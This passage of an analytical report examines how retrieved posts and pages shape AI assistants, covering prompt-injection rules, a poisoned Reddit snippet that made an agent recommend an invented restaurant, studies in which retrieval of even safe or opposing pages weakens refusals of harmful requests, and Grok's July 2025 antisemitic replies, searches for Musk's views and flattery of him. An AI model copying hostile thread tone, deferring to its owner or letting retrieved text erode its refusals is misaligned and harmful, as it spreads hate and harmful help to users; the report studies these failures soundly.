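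If Indig is right, OpenAI made no decision about Reddit; Google changed a setting for its own reasons, and a supplier passed the effect on. The analytics company Semrush doubted that the setting alone could explain so large a fall and thought OpenAI might also have deliberately rebalanced ChatGPT's sources. Its data give this some support, because Wikipedia's citations also dropped sharply. Wikipedia articles tend to rank near the top of Google's results, so losing the deeper results should have affected them much less than it affected Reddit threads. Both sites later regained their lead.

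A weaker version of the developer-control view can still hold if Indig's explanation is right, because OpenAI kept the power to reverse the change by buying its results elsewhere. That power is of limited use to a company that hasn't noticed a change or doesn't know its cause, and outside analysts took weeks to identify Google's setting as even a possible cause.

Grokipedia also fits the view poorly. Klonick and DiResta classify its halted corrections as invisible source skew, but the AI company that halted them did not develop the assistants that cited Grokipedia most.

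### Licences and logins

OpenAI and Reddit announced a data partnership in May 2024, and Reddit also has a licensing deal with Google. Klonick and DiResta write that each is reportedly worth about $60 million to $70 million. According to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025), these deals are why Reddit's content appears so regularly in AI answers.

A licence gives a developer access to content but doesn't seem to require the developer to use it. The partnership did not prevent the fall in August. An assistant could also rely on Reddit without either deal. In the autumn of 2025, Reddit received 6.3% of citations on the AI search engine Perplexity, more than any other website, although the company behind Perplexity was not part of either agreement.

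The agreements matter more because Reddit can refuse access to developers without one. It already blocks simple automated requests, so the open-source agents in the Cornell tests normally saw only search snippets of its threads, and the researchers had to use an outside archive to test full threads. Everything-PR's *Reddit Logged-In Only Plan* (November 2026) described a plan to limit Reddit to logged-in users. Under such a rule, an assistant without a licence could lose access to most of Reddit, and its developer couldn't restore the threads by rewriting a prompt or a filter.

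Reddit could probably afford to refuse. It earns most of its money from advertising, and its sales reached $805 million in the second quarter of 2026. It told Axios that the loss of citations had "no meaningful impact" on its business, since language models account for little of its traffic. Investors care more about Reddit's data sales to AI companies. Its shares fell 21% after it announced no new data licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

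The platform can therefore overrule a developer on access, and a developer can overrule the platform by ignoring it. But the power over access belongs to Reddit's management, since the volunteers who run r/biohackers can't sign or end a licence.

### Obeying a page and believing it

Developers also write rules for how an assistant treats the text it retrieves. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, give search results and other tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat an instruction on a page as information about the page, not as an order. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models, has the same rule.

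These rules defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides orders to the model in a web page. For example, someone might post a comment telling any AI that reads it to ignore its user and recommend a certain restaurant. A model that follows the rules will notice the order and carry on with the user's question.

But a comment can mislead a model without containing instructions. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin and added a sentence recommending an invented Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the thread. The sentence was written like a tip for diners, and a model could repeat it while fully following the rule on authority, which doesn't cover whether a stranger's recommendation is true.

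A rule about belief would be harder to write, because the value of a comment depends on the question. Customers' experiences are good evidence of how hard it is to cancel a broadband contract but poor evidence that a peptide is safe. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites, but Claude has to judge which websites are unreliable. It learned to make that judgement in training, which Anthropic controls, though not with the precision of a written rule. If training has taught a model to trust popular Reddit comments, the voters and moderators who decide which comments become popular will affect what it believes, and the developer's rules will not prevent this.

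### Choosing a source and choosing its contents

A developer has coarse control over sources. In the earlier example, an assistant read 20 of 1,000 posts about a refugee centre, and 60 of the 1,000 were hostile. If the developer lets it read only three, with neutral ranking and no removals, the expected number of hostile posts falls from 1.2 to 0.18, but they still make up 6% of what the assistant reads on average. To change that percentage, someone has to remove posts, rank them differently or filter them one by one. A developer can build such a filter, just as it can block a site or rewrite a system prompt, but it would then be moderating thousands of communities it knows little about.

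Cutting one source also makes the assistant rely more on others. In Discovered Labs' data, documentation pages grew from 36.9% to 55.1% of ChatGPT's citations between late 2025 and September 2026, while Reddit's share shrank. Companies often write the documentation for their own products. In those cases, OpenAI still relies on text written by others, but it now trusts vendors more and Reddit's moderators less.

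ChatGPT also still uses Reddit heavily for some questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a search from late August, after the decline, in which ChatGPT picked one subreddit, searched back through 3,650 days of posts and drew six of the answer's eight citations from that subreddit. OpenAI's system chose the subreddit, but the subreddit's moderators had spent up to ten years deciding which posts to leave up.

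## The case that retrieval weakens safeguards whatever the source

People who credit the moderators and people who credit the developer agree that an assistant's behaviour depends on which text it reads. A third view is that much of the harm comes from retrieving relevant text at all. If so, an assistant that read only accurate, well-moderated pages would still comply with some requests it would refuse without retrieval, and neither Reddit's moderators nor OpenAI's choice of sources could fully prevent this.

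Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments on refusals. What an assistant refuses is part of its values, so these experiments test values more directly than those with invented restaurants and cryptocurrencies did.

### Refusals with and without retrieval

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models: small open versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered on its own, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as one that could search the open web through DuckDuckGo. The agents decided whether to search.

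The researchers used four sets of prompts: questions about stereotypes, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries; requests for discriminatory content; unsafe questions on subjects such as violence and fraud; and harmful tasks for web agents, such as spreading misinformation. An automated grader scored the answers for refusal, bias and harmfulness. The table shows refusal rates averaged across the five models.

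| Prompts | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web, with safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 90% | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| Discriminatory content | 75% | 53% | 52% | 58% |
| Unsafe questions | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Harmful web tasks | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen refused 96% of the unsafe questions without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the open web. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 96%, 85% and 89%.

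Agents that could retrieve only from Wikipedia, where volunteers check the articles, still showed between 75% and 96% of the fall in refusals seen with the open web, depending on the prompts. This is the best evidence in the experiment for the third view, that retrieval weakens safeguards whatever the source, because the Wikipedia agents should have kept most of their refusals if bad sources caused the problem.

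Refusals can fall without a large rise in harm. On the unsafe questions, the average safety score fell only from 4.91 to 4.58 out of 5 with the open web, so many of the extra answers were probably mild. The stereotype results are harder to interpret. In one example, when asked whether men or women are more often victims of domestic violence, the agent with Wikipedia emphasised female victims. Yu and colleagues accept that statistics support this emphasis but worry that it could reinforce a stereotype. A lower score on such a question may reflect a change in the facts an assistant presents rather than a weaker safeguard.

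The safety prompts told the agents to consider ethical problems before searching and to check their answers afterwards. On average, the prompts recovered between a quarter and a half of the refusals lost when the agents used the open web, but they did not fully restore any of the five models to its refusal rate without retrieval. The researchers also built a second web agent with different software. There the prompts fully restored the refusal rate in one case, the Llama version, which refused 61% of the harmful web tasks without them and 82% with them, the same rate as Llama without retrieval.

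Yu and colleagues also compared the agents with versions of the four open models altered to suppress refusals. They write that agents built on ordinary models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". The refusal rates they report support this for only half of the prompts. Agents without safety prompts refused less often than the altered model in 14 of 24 comparisons on stereotypes and discriminatory content, but in none of 24 on unsafe questions and harmful tasks. Some of the altered models also still refused often, including Mistral's, which refused 93% of the stereotype questions.

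In another test on Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline. Running four searches with up to ten documents each, or making the search more accurate, made little further difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy.

However, besides the retrieved text, their agents had tools and instructions to search and summarise, which the plain models lacked. The researchers suggest that such instructions may lead a model to treat a harmful request as a research task. This experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instructions.

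### Pages that argue against the harmful act

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tried to separate these causes by choosing the page in advance. They matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and for stance. A page at stance level 1 opposes the harmful act, as a safety warning or fact-check does, and a page at level 5 supplies what was requested. Every page scored at least 3 for relevance, and each request had at most one page at each stance level.

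Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests with and without these pages. The models read saved copies, so changes to the live web could not affect the results. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

The average score rose 25%, from 1.80 with no page to 2.25 with a page at level 1. Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox". The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and in Gemma the score fell slightly.

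The 25% figure is based on average scores on a scale that starts at 1, so it does not mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. The share of answers scoring 3 or more gives a better sense of retrieval's overall effect. It rose from 24.6% with no page to 46.4% with pages of all stances.

The choice of models also affects the 25% figure. Four of the eight belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and a page opposing the act raised their scores by an average of 0.70. For the other four, the average increase was 0.20, or about 12%.

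Nawal and colleagues think a warning can make a model more compliant because text about a subject activates what the model already learned about it in training. They examined two Qwen models on requests where an opposing page had raised the harm score. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page, so the models were not simply copying it.

They also measured how likely the models were to begin an answer with a refusal. For the smaller of the two models:

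- The probability was 83% with no page and 18% with a page opposing the act.
- It rose to 65% when the researchers replaced the page's harmful terms with neutral ones but kept its warnings.
- It was 77% with a page on an unrelated subject.

This fits their explanation, but the sample needs clarifying. They report using 50 affected requests per model for this test, although they had found only 26 and 28 in the pools they say they drew from.

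### Three parts of the added harm

Nawal and colleagues divide the added harm, the rise in score over no retrieval, into three parts:

added harm = relevance + (one-step effect × B) + stance effect × (stance level − 1) / 4

B is 1 if the model fetches the page and answers the harmful request in one step, and 0 if it does them in separate steps. The last term is zero for a page at level 1 and counts in full for a page at level 5.

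To estimate the one-step effect, the researchers gave a model the same page through the same tool in two ways. The model either received the harmful request together with the link, or first fetched the page on a harmless instruction and then received the harmful request. The average score was 2.66 in one step and 2.44 in two. They suggest that a model that has already begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. Adding a harmless exchange before the combined request lowered the score by only about a third as much as separating the steps did, so the extra turn alone does not explain the difference.

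The stance effect is the difference between the average scores for pages at levels 5 and 1, 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. The paper does not report an estimate for relevance, but a page at level 1 adds 0.45 in total, and subtracting the one-step effect of 0.22 leaves 0.23 for relevance.

| Part of the added harm | Page that opposes the act (level 1) | Average over all pages | Page that supplies what the request asks for (level 5) |
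|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant text is present | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Fetching and answering in one step | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Stance of the page | 0 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.11 |

The split between the top two rows is approximate, because it assumes the one-step effect is the same at every stance level. In a separate test of six models with level 5 pages, the effect was 0.29. If the effect is smaller for pages that oppose the act, relevance accounts for more than 0.23.

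Better sources can reduce only the part of the rise due to stance. That part is 0.41 of the average rise of 0.86, or just under half, which gives some support to both sides of the dispute. For the four models outside the Qwen family, stance accounts for about 60% of the rise, so the choice of sources matters more.

But removing the whole stance part would require every page on the subject to argue against the harmful act. Moderators normally remove the worst material and leave neutral discussion up. If platforms removed all pages at levels 4 and 5 and the assistant read equally from the other levels, the average score would fall from 2.66 to about 2.56, which removes only about 12% of the added harm.

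The gain is small because harm rises unevenly with stance, while the formula assumes an even rise. The average score jumps from 2.25 at level 1 to 2.73 at level 2, stays almost flat to level 4, and reaches 2.91 at level 5. Pages at level 2 discuss the subject without supplying the requested material, so a moderator would rarely have a reason to delete them.

A platform could reduce the part of the effect that comes from relevance by removing a subject altogether. When Nawal and colleagues substituted pages on unrelated subjects, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 with no page. Some of these pages gave instructions for hacking cash machines or making illegal drugs, yet they did not raise compliance with requests about other subjects. A ban on a whole subject, or a developer's decision not to search for it, could therefore work, but users with legitimate questions would also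 lose the relevant pages.

This result also rules out the broadest version of the third view, because fetching a page weakens safeguards only when the page is relevant to the harmful request. Platforms cannot influence the one-step effect, since the developer decides when an assistant fetches pages and when it answers.

### Larger models

Nawal and colleagues ran shorter versions of their tests on six larger models, using only pages that oppose the harmful act. In a separate test, they let models decide whether to fetch a page.

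| Model | Rise in harm score with an opposing page | One-step effect | Harmful requests for which it chose to fetch a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | – |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.08 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.31 | 8.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.26 (Claude 3.7) | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 | −0.37 | 18.2% |

The researchers say the paradox holds in all six models, but in three of them the rise was less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

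The figures in the first column also leave out requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the 320 requests. On these requests, an opposing page lowered the harm score by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. Nawal and colleagues exclude them because such pages usually discuss copyright enforcement rather than the work itself. That distinction is reasonable, but the averages for the eight open models include copyright requests. If the larger models received the same mix of requests, including copyright would make the overall effect negative in four of the six.

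The last column concerns exposure, or how often a model fetches a page for a harmful request. In the main experiment the model received a relevant page every time, so the harm scores measure roughly the effect of a page once it has been retrieved. When the models could choose, most of the larger ones rarely fetched anything for a harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest rise in harm score, 0.61, but fetched a page for only 8.1% of requests. If those requests were typical, the average rise over all requests would be about 0.05. Small models were less selective, and the smallest Qwen model fetched a page for 85.1% of requests.

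Larger models also seem to be less affected than smaller ones in the same family. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma at four sizes. On unsafe questions, Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate by 31 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On harmful web tasks, the drop shrank from 58 points to 21, which is still large. In the Qwen family, the one-step effect was 0.41 at 3 billion parameters and 0.21 at 32 billion.

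Yu and colleagues found weaker refusals in a finished product. Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, refused 79% of the unsafe questions, compared with 97% for a plain model. But Operator also had many other tools and may have run on a different model, so retrieval is only one possible cause. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and no comparable results are available for the current ones.

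### Other tests with safe pages

An earlier experiment found that safe documents could lead to unsafe answers. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Automated judges found nothing unsafe in the paragraphs for 94.7% of the questions.

With these safe paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o. It rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it fell for two of the eleven models. One of those two, an older Gemma model, was poor at finding information in documents and often refused harmless questions, so its apparent safety is misleading.

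Unsafe paragraphs led to unsafe answers more often than safe ones did, in 31.5% of cases for Llama-3-8B. But they were so rare that replacing all of them with safe ones would have removed only about 15% of that model's total rise in unsafe answers. This is close to the 12% estimated above for removing the worst pages from Nawal and colleagues' collection, although the two experiments measure harm differently.

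An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a page on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added material from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

The newest test gives the third view less support. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. They tested each model in four conditions: with no articles, with an article that contained the answer, with articles on the same subject without it, and with random harmless articles. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

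All five models gave harmful answers most often when the article contained the answer. When the article covered the subject but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often. Phi's rate stayed slightly higher than without retrieval, and Qwen's stayed clearly higher. Every model was safest with random articles, so a longer context does not seem to be the cause.

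This is only a partial replication, and Qwen is again the model most affected. The result may be weaker partly because the researchers chose their pages differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to check that the articles on the subject did not contain the answer. An and colleagues checked whether their paragraphs were unsafe, so some "safe" paragraphs may have contained useful parts of an answer.

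The instructions may also matter. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to use only the articles, and many replied that the articles did not contain the information. Such a reply is harmless, but it isn't a refusal on principle, and the same model might have answered if allowed to use its own knowledge. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because An and colleagues gave similar ones and still found a rise.

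The result for articles that contained the answer suggests that better moderation would not solve the problem. These were ordinary Wikipedia articles on subjects such as weapons and fraud. When models retrieved them, 66% of answers supplied the harmful information, averaged over the five models, compared with 17% without retrieval. Wikipedia's editors have little reason to delete an accurate article about a historical weapon, and a check on accuracy would not catch a reliable, well-moderated page that is useful for a harmful purpose.

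### How far the findings extend

All four experiments relied on automated graders, which do not always agree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, though the judges showed similar trends across conditions. Nawal and colleagues also had people rescore 400 answers, and GPT-4o's agreement with the main human scorer was 0.74. Errors of this size matter little for the large effects in the small Qwen models, but they make it hard to conclude much from a rise of 0.07 in o4-mini.

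None of the experiments focused on live posts from X or Reddit. Three used Wikipedia for some or all of their pages, and the open-web agents could retrieve almost any kind of site. A user's post may affect a model differently from an encyclopedia article because it is shorter and more personal, and it may be openly hostile.

A larger limit is the use of harmful requests in testing. Most people who ask Grok about car deliveries, or Reddit Answers about broadband, are not asking for anything an assistant should refuse. Yu and colleagues tested Llama on 250 harmless prompts and scored the answers for harmful content. The average was 4.39 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.45 with the open web, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could detect harmful content, but not changes in the answers' opinions or recommendations.

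## Posts or instructions: what caused Grok's failures in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, in public replies to users on X, Grok praised Hitler and insulted people with Jewish surnames. Unlike the experiments on refusals, these failures occurred in a live product that was reading live posts. Each of the three views about control offers an explanation. Grok's developer, then called xAI, also published its own explanation.

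### The timeline

xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before, and news reports at first knew about only one of the changes. As Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI added lines to the public system prompt over the 4 July weekend. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI disclosed the other change only when it apologised.

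| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | An update to the bot's software goes live |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the offensive replies |
| Tuesday 8 July, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Wednesday 9 July | Musk blames users' prompts; xAI unveils Grok 4 |
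| Friday 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and explains the update |

The best-known reply began when a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. According to Maginative (2025), Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." "Every damn time" is an antisemitic meme. A troll account using the name Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the source video for the screenshot on TikTok, dated 2021, and the troll account seemed to have no connection to the woman in it.

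Users then asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok answered Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Grok got the facts about the woman wrong, but its praise for Hitler was a failure of values.

### xAI's explanation

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's statement. The company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which added old instructions that xAI had stopped using. It said the language model had not changed and its other Grok products were unaffected. For 16 hours, these instructions made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

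Some of the old lines were harmless, such as one about replying in the user's language. Others told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetic about unpopular opinions, and that it should leave out links and citations. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
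- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread.

In this account, the posts and the instructions both caused the failures. The posts supplied the hateful text, and the instructions increased its effect on Grok's replies once Grok had read it. xAI singles out the posts in the thread where someone had tagged Grok. Grok didn't need the X Search tool to find those posts, so the ranking of search results would have mattered little.

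### The evidence for each cause

Grok had plenty of extremist material to copy. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into "recommending a second Holocaust", and that the Hitler answer appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right platform Gab. But accounts like these had been on X for years, so their presence alone can't explain why the failures happened on 8 July and not a week earlier.

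The instructions fit the timing much better than the posts do, and earlier failures also make them a plausible cause. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its prompt, according to Czopek. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told CNN that extra words in a prompt sometimes do very little and sometimes push a model over "a tipping point" (Morrow and Eadicicco, *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*).

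It is less clear which instructions mattered. On 8 July Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had a conservative bias after the change to its public prompt. In one answer, Grok reportedly said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the same day that it disabled the bot, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show whether that line or the old instructions had caused it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found that the line was soon back in the system prompt of Grok 4, which had other problems that week but no outbreak on the same scale. This suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause the outbreak, although Grok 4 was also a different model.

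None of the instructions that xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from somewhere else. Riedl said that a model has to be trained on conspiracy theories before it can talk about them. Solomon Messing of New York University, who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one prompt line to hold back Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. But Messing spoke before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so he was judging only the milder line that was already public.

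On 12 July Musk also pointed to the model, writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This seems to conflict with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model. They could both be right if training had made Grok able to write such replies and the old instructions led it to do so. In that case, deleting the instructions removed the trigger but left Grok able to write them.

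Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That fits the replies to people who were openly baiting Grok, but not the Steinberg reply, where the user had only asked who the woman was. Engadget reported that Grok made Nazi references without prompting in some cases, and Messing thought that baiting explained only part of what happened.

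Grok's antisemitism could be called "unprompted" because the user didn't ask for it, even if the thread already contained some, or because nothing in the thread was antisemitic. xAI's explanation, that Grok copied the thread's tone, covers the first case. But the troll's remark about "future fascists" was cruel without being antisemitic. If the rest of the thread wasn't antisemitic either, copying its tone would explain why Grok was hostile but not why it singled out a Jewish surname. The model's training would then be a more likely source of the antisemitism.

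Grok's own explanation, according to The Decoder, was that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". This is poor evidence, because a language model can't inspect changes to its own software, and Grok may have been repeating what people on X were saying.

### A test that outsiders could not run

To separate these explanations, someone would have to replay the threads from 8 July and change one thing at a time.

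| Suspected cause | Change to make in the replay |
|---|---|
| Posts | Replace the hostile posts in the thread with neutral ones |
| Instructions | Delete the old instructions |
| Model | Give the same thread and instructions to a different model |
| Users' prompting | Replace the leading question with a neutral one |

If the antisemitic replies stop after a change, the outbreak depended on whatever the tester changed. More than one change might stop them. For example, if the instructions made Grok copy hateful posts, removing either the instructions or the posts would work. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 versions of each thread. If an antisemitic reply appears in one run in 100, a tester needs about 300 runs of a version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. All 16 versions would take about 4,800 runs per thread, which would cost xAI little.

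xAI ran the part of this test that concerns instructions. It also said that, after the fix, it simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies. But its statement gives no failure rates and doesn't mention replacing the posts or the model. It is reasonable evidence that the instructions were necessary for the outbreak, but it doesn't show that the posts were.

Outsiders did not have the code, and their record of the threads was incomplete because X had deleted many of Grok's replies and the Steinberg account was gone. xAI had published its system prompts since May, but separate software added the old instructions, so people reading the public prompt blamed a different line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI had also published little about its training data or alignment methods.

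Members of Congress asked xAI whether its tests before the July update had shown any warning signs, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). In its statement, xAI said it tests the whole bot, including its prompt and tools, before releasing changes, but didn't explain why those tests missed the old instructions.

Even without the full test, the outbreak fits the developer-control view best. xAI changed the instructions hours before the outbreak, and nobody has reported a change in X's moderation that night. If xAI is right about the threads, stricter moderation could have prevented some of the replies, so moderators had some control, but how much depended on instructions they hadn't written. The outbreak provides little evidence for or against the view that retrieval weakens safeguards regardless of the text's source,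 because xAI blamed hateful posts and an instruction to match their tone, not the mere presence of relevant text.

### How often users choose the post

Two studies of Grok's public replies suggest that users usually choose at least one of the posts it reads. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 79.8% of 169,137 requests collected from March to May 2025 were replies in existing threads. In *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, the share was about 93% of 41,735 interactions sampled from August to November 2025, and half of all requests came deep in a conversation. The two teams sampled differently, so the gap may not reflect a change in how people use Grok.

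Some of these users asked Grok to judge a post, while others argued with an earlier answer from Grok or wanted a joke or a translation. In most cases, though, the user had brought Grok into a conversation that other people had started. Ranking may have helped the user find the thread, but it didn't determine whether Grok would read it. Moderators could still act before Grok read the thread. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median request came 5.2 hours after the thread began, so a post that X removed within an hour or two would usually be gone by then.

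Grok doesn't always agree with the posts users ask it to check. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". Of the original posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers usually couldn't tell what Grok had relied on besides the post itself.

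Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, looked for toxic replies in 1.1 million posts by Grok and its users from March to October 2025. Their software flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. The researchers read these and found two main patterns: users had asked Grok to play a character, or Grok had copied a user's hostile tone. The second pattern resembles what xAI described in July.

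The 0.09% figure is almost certainly too low for July. The software found no identity attacks, even though the period included the day Grok praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. A toxicity detector may also miss a coded phrase such as "every damn time".

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison asked it to name, in one word, the side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", wrote that his stance "could provide context", and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok ran similar searches for questions about abortion,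 immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

Grok's system prompt contained no instruction to look for Musk's views, but it did contain one to seek sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation. The wording of the question also affected the response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

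This episode is more directly about values than most retrieval failures, because it concerns whom Grok treats as an authority. It doesn't fully fit any of the three views. Moderators played no visible part, and xAI had not told Grok to consult Musk. The habit came from the model's training, which xAI controls, though it was apparently a side effect. It also gave Musk influence that other users lacked, since Grok could use his posts on a subject as evidence when forming its answer.

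Grok may look up Musk's opinion without following it. In another run that Willison describes, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". Two runs are too few to show that the sources changed the answer. A better test would be to ask the question many times with Musk's account excluded from the search and many times without that restriction. SpaceXSI's account filters would now allow this, although news articles about Musk's views could still appear in the results.

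### The surname loop

Grok 4 also failed when people asked for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, answered "Hitler".

Grok produced an offensive name on 8 July, and people and news outlets repeated it. The next model found those pages and treated them as information about itself. The two failures had different immediate causes, even though the words were almost the same. xAI attributed the first to old instructions and the second to a web search.

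X could delete Grok's original posts, but not the screenshots and articles on other sites. Many of those articles accurately reported that Grok had called itself MechaHitler, so a check on source quality might well have approved them. Grok's error was using a true report about a scandal to answer a question about its name. This gives some support to the third view, because good sources still led to a bad answer, but Grok got a fact about itself wrong rather than complying with a request it should have refused.

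### Whether the fixes worked

After the July outbreak, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt parts of the bot's software and said it had added pre-release checks. In the revised prompt, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from X users and the media are biased. It kept the line about politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". In this report's terms, xAI was trying to lower the conditional effect of users' posts without changing which posts Grok could read.

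On 15 July xAI added another instruction for Grok 4, to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The company had already said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

Later evidence suggests that Grok became less likely to copy users' extremism. Mei and colleagues, whose data begin a month after the July failures, saw little sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Grok often defended its answers and usually agreed when asked to reproach a user for hate speech.

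A more direct test comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), in which a simulated user complained that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly". Grok gave the strongest possible condemnation of Nazism at every turn of the conversation, as it did for a neutral user. But the study tested the model rather than the bot on X, and it didn't recreate a thread full of extremist posts or add faulty instructions, so it can't rule out another failure like July's.

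The evidence about Musk is more mixed. For a period, Grok later praised him absurdly, claiming that he would excel at almost anything users suggested. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to PC Gamer. The praise doesn't show that Grok had gone back to searching for his posts, because a model can praise its owner without looking anything up. In November 2026, Grok criticised Musk for associating with a Nazi on X, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*. Grok clearly doesn't always defer to him, but single replies can't show how often it does.

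Grok's other serious failures in 2026 do not closely repeat those of July 2025. In January, users had it make sexualised images of real people without their consent. That failure came from users' requests rather than from posts Grok had retrieved. xAI limited the image tool to paying users. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this was "a blunt instrument" that did not address the underlying alignment problem.

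An incident in August was more like the July failures. Users got Grok to publish false and violent statements by asking it to repeat text from their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK (2026). As in many of the July threads, users chose the text that Grok read, but this time they had also written it and told Grok to repeat it.

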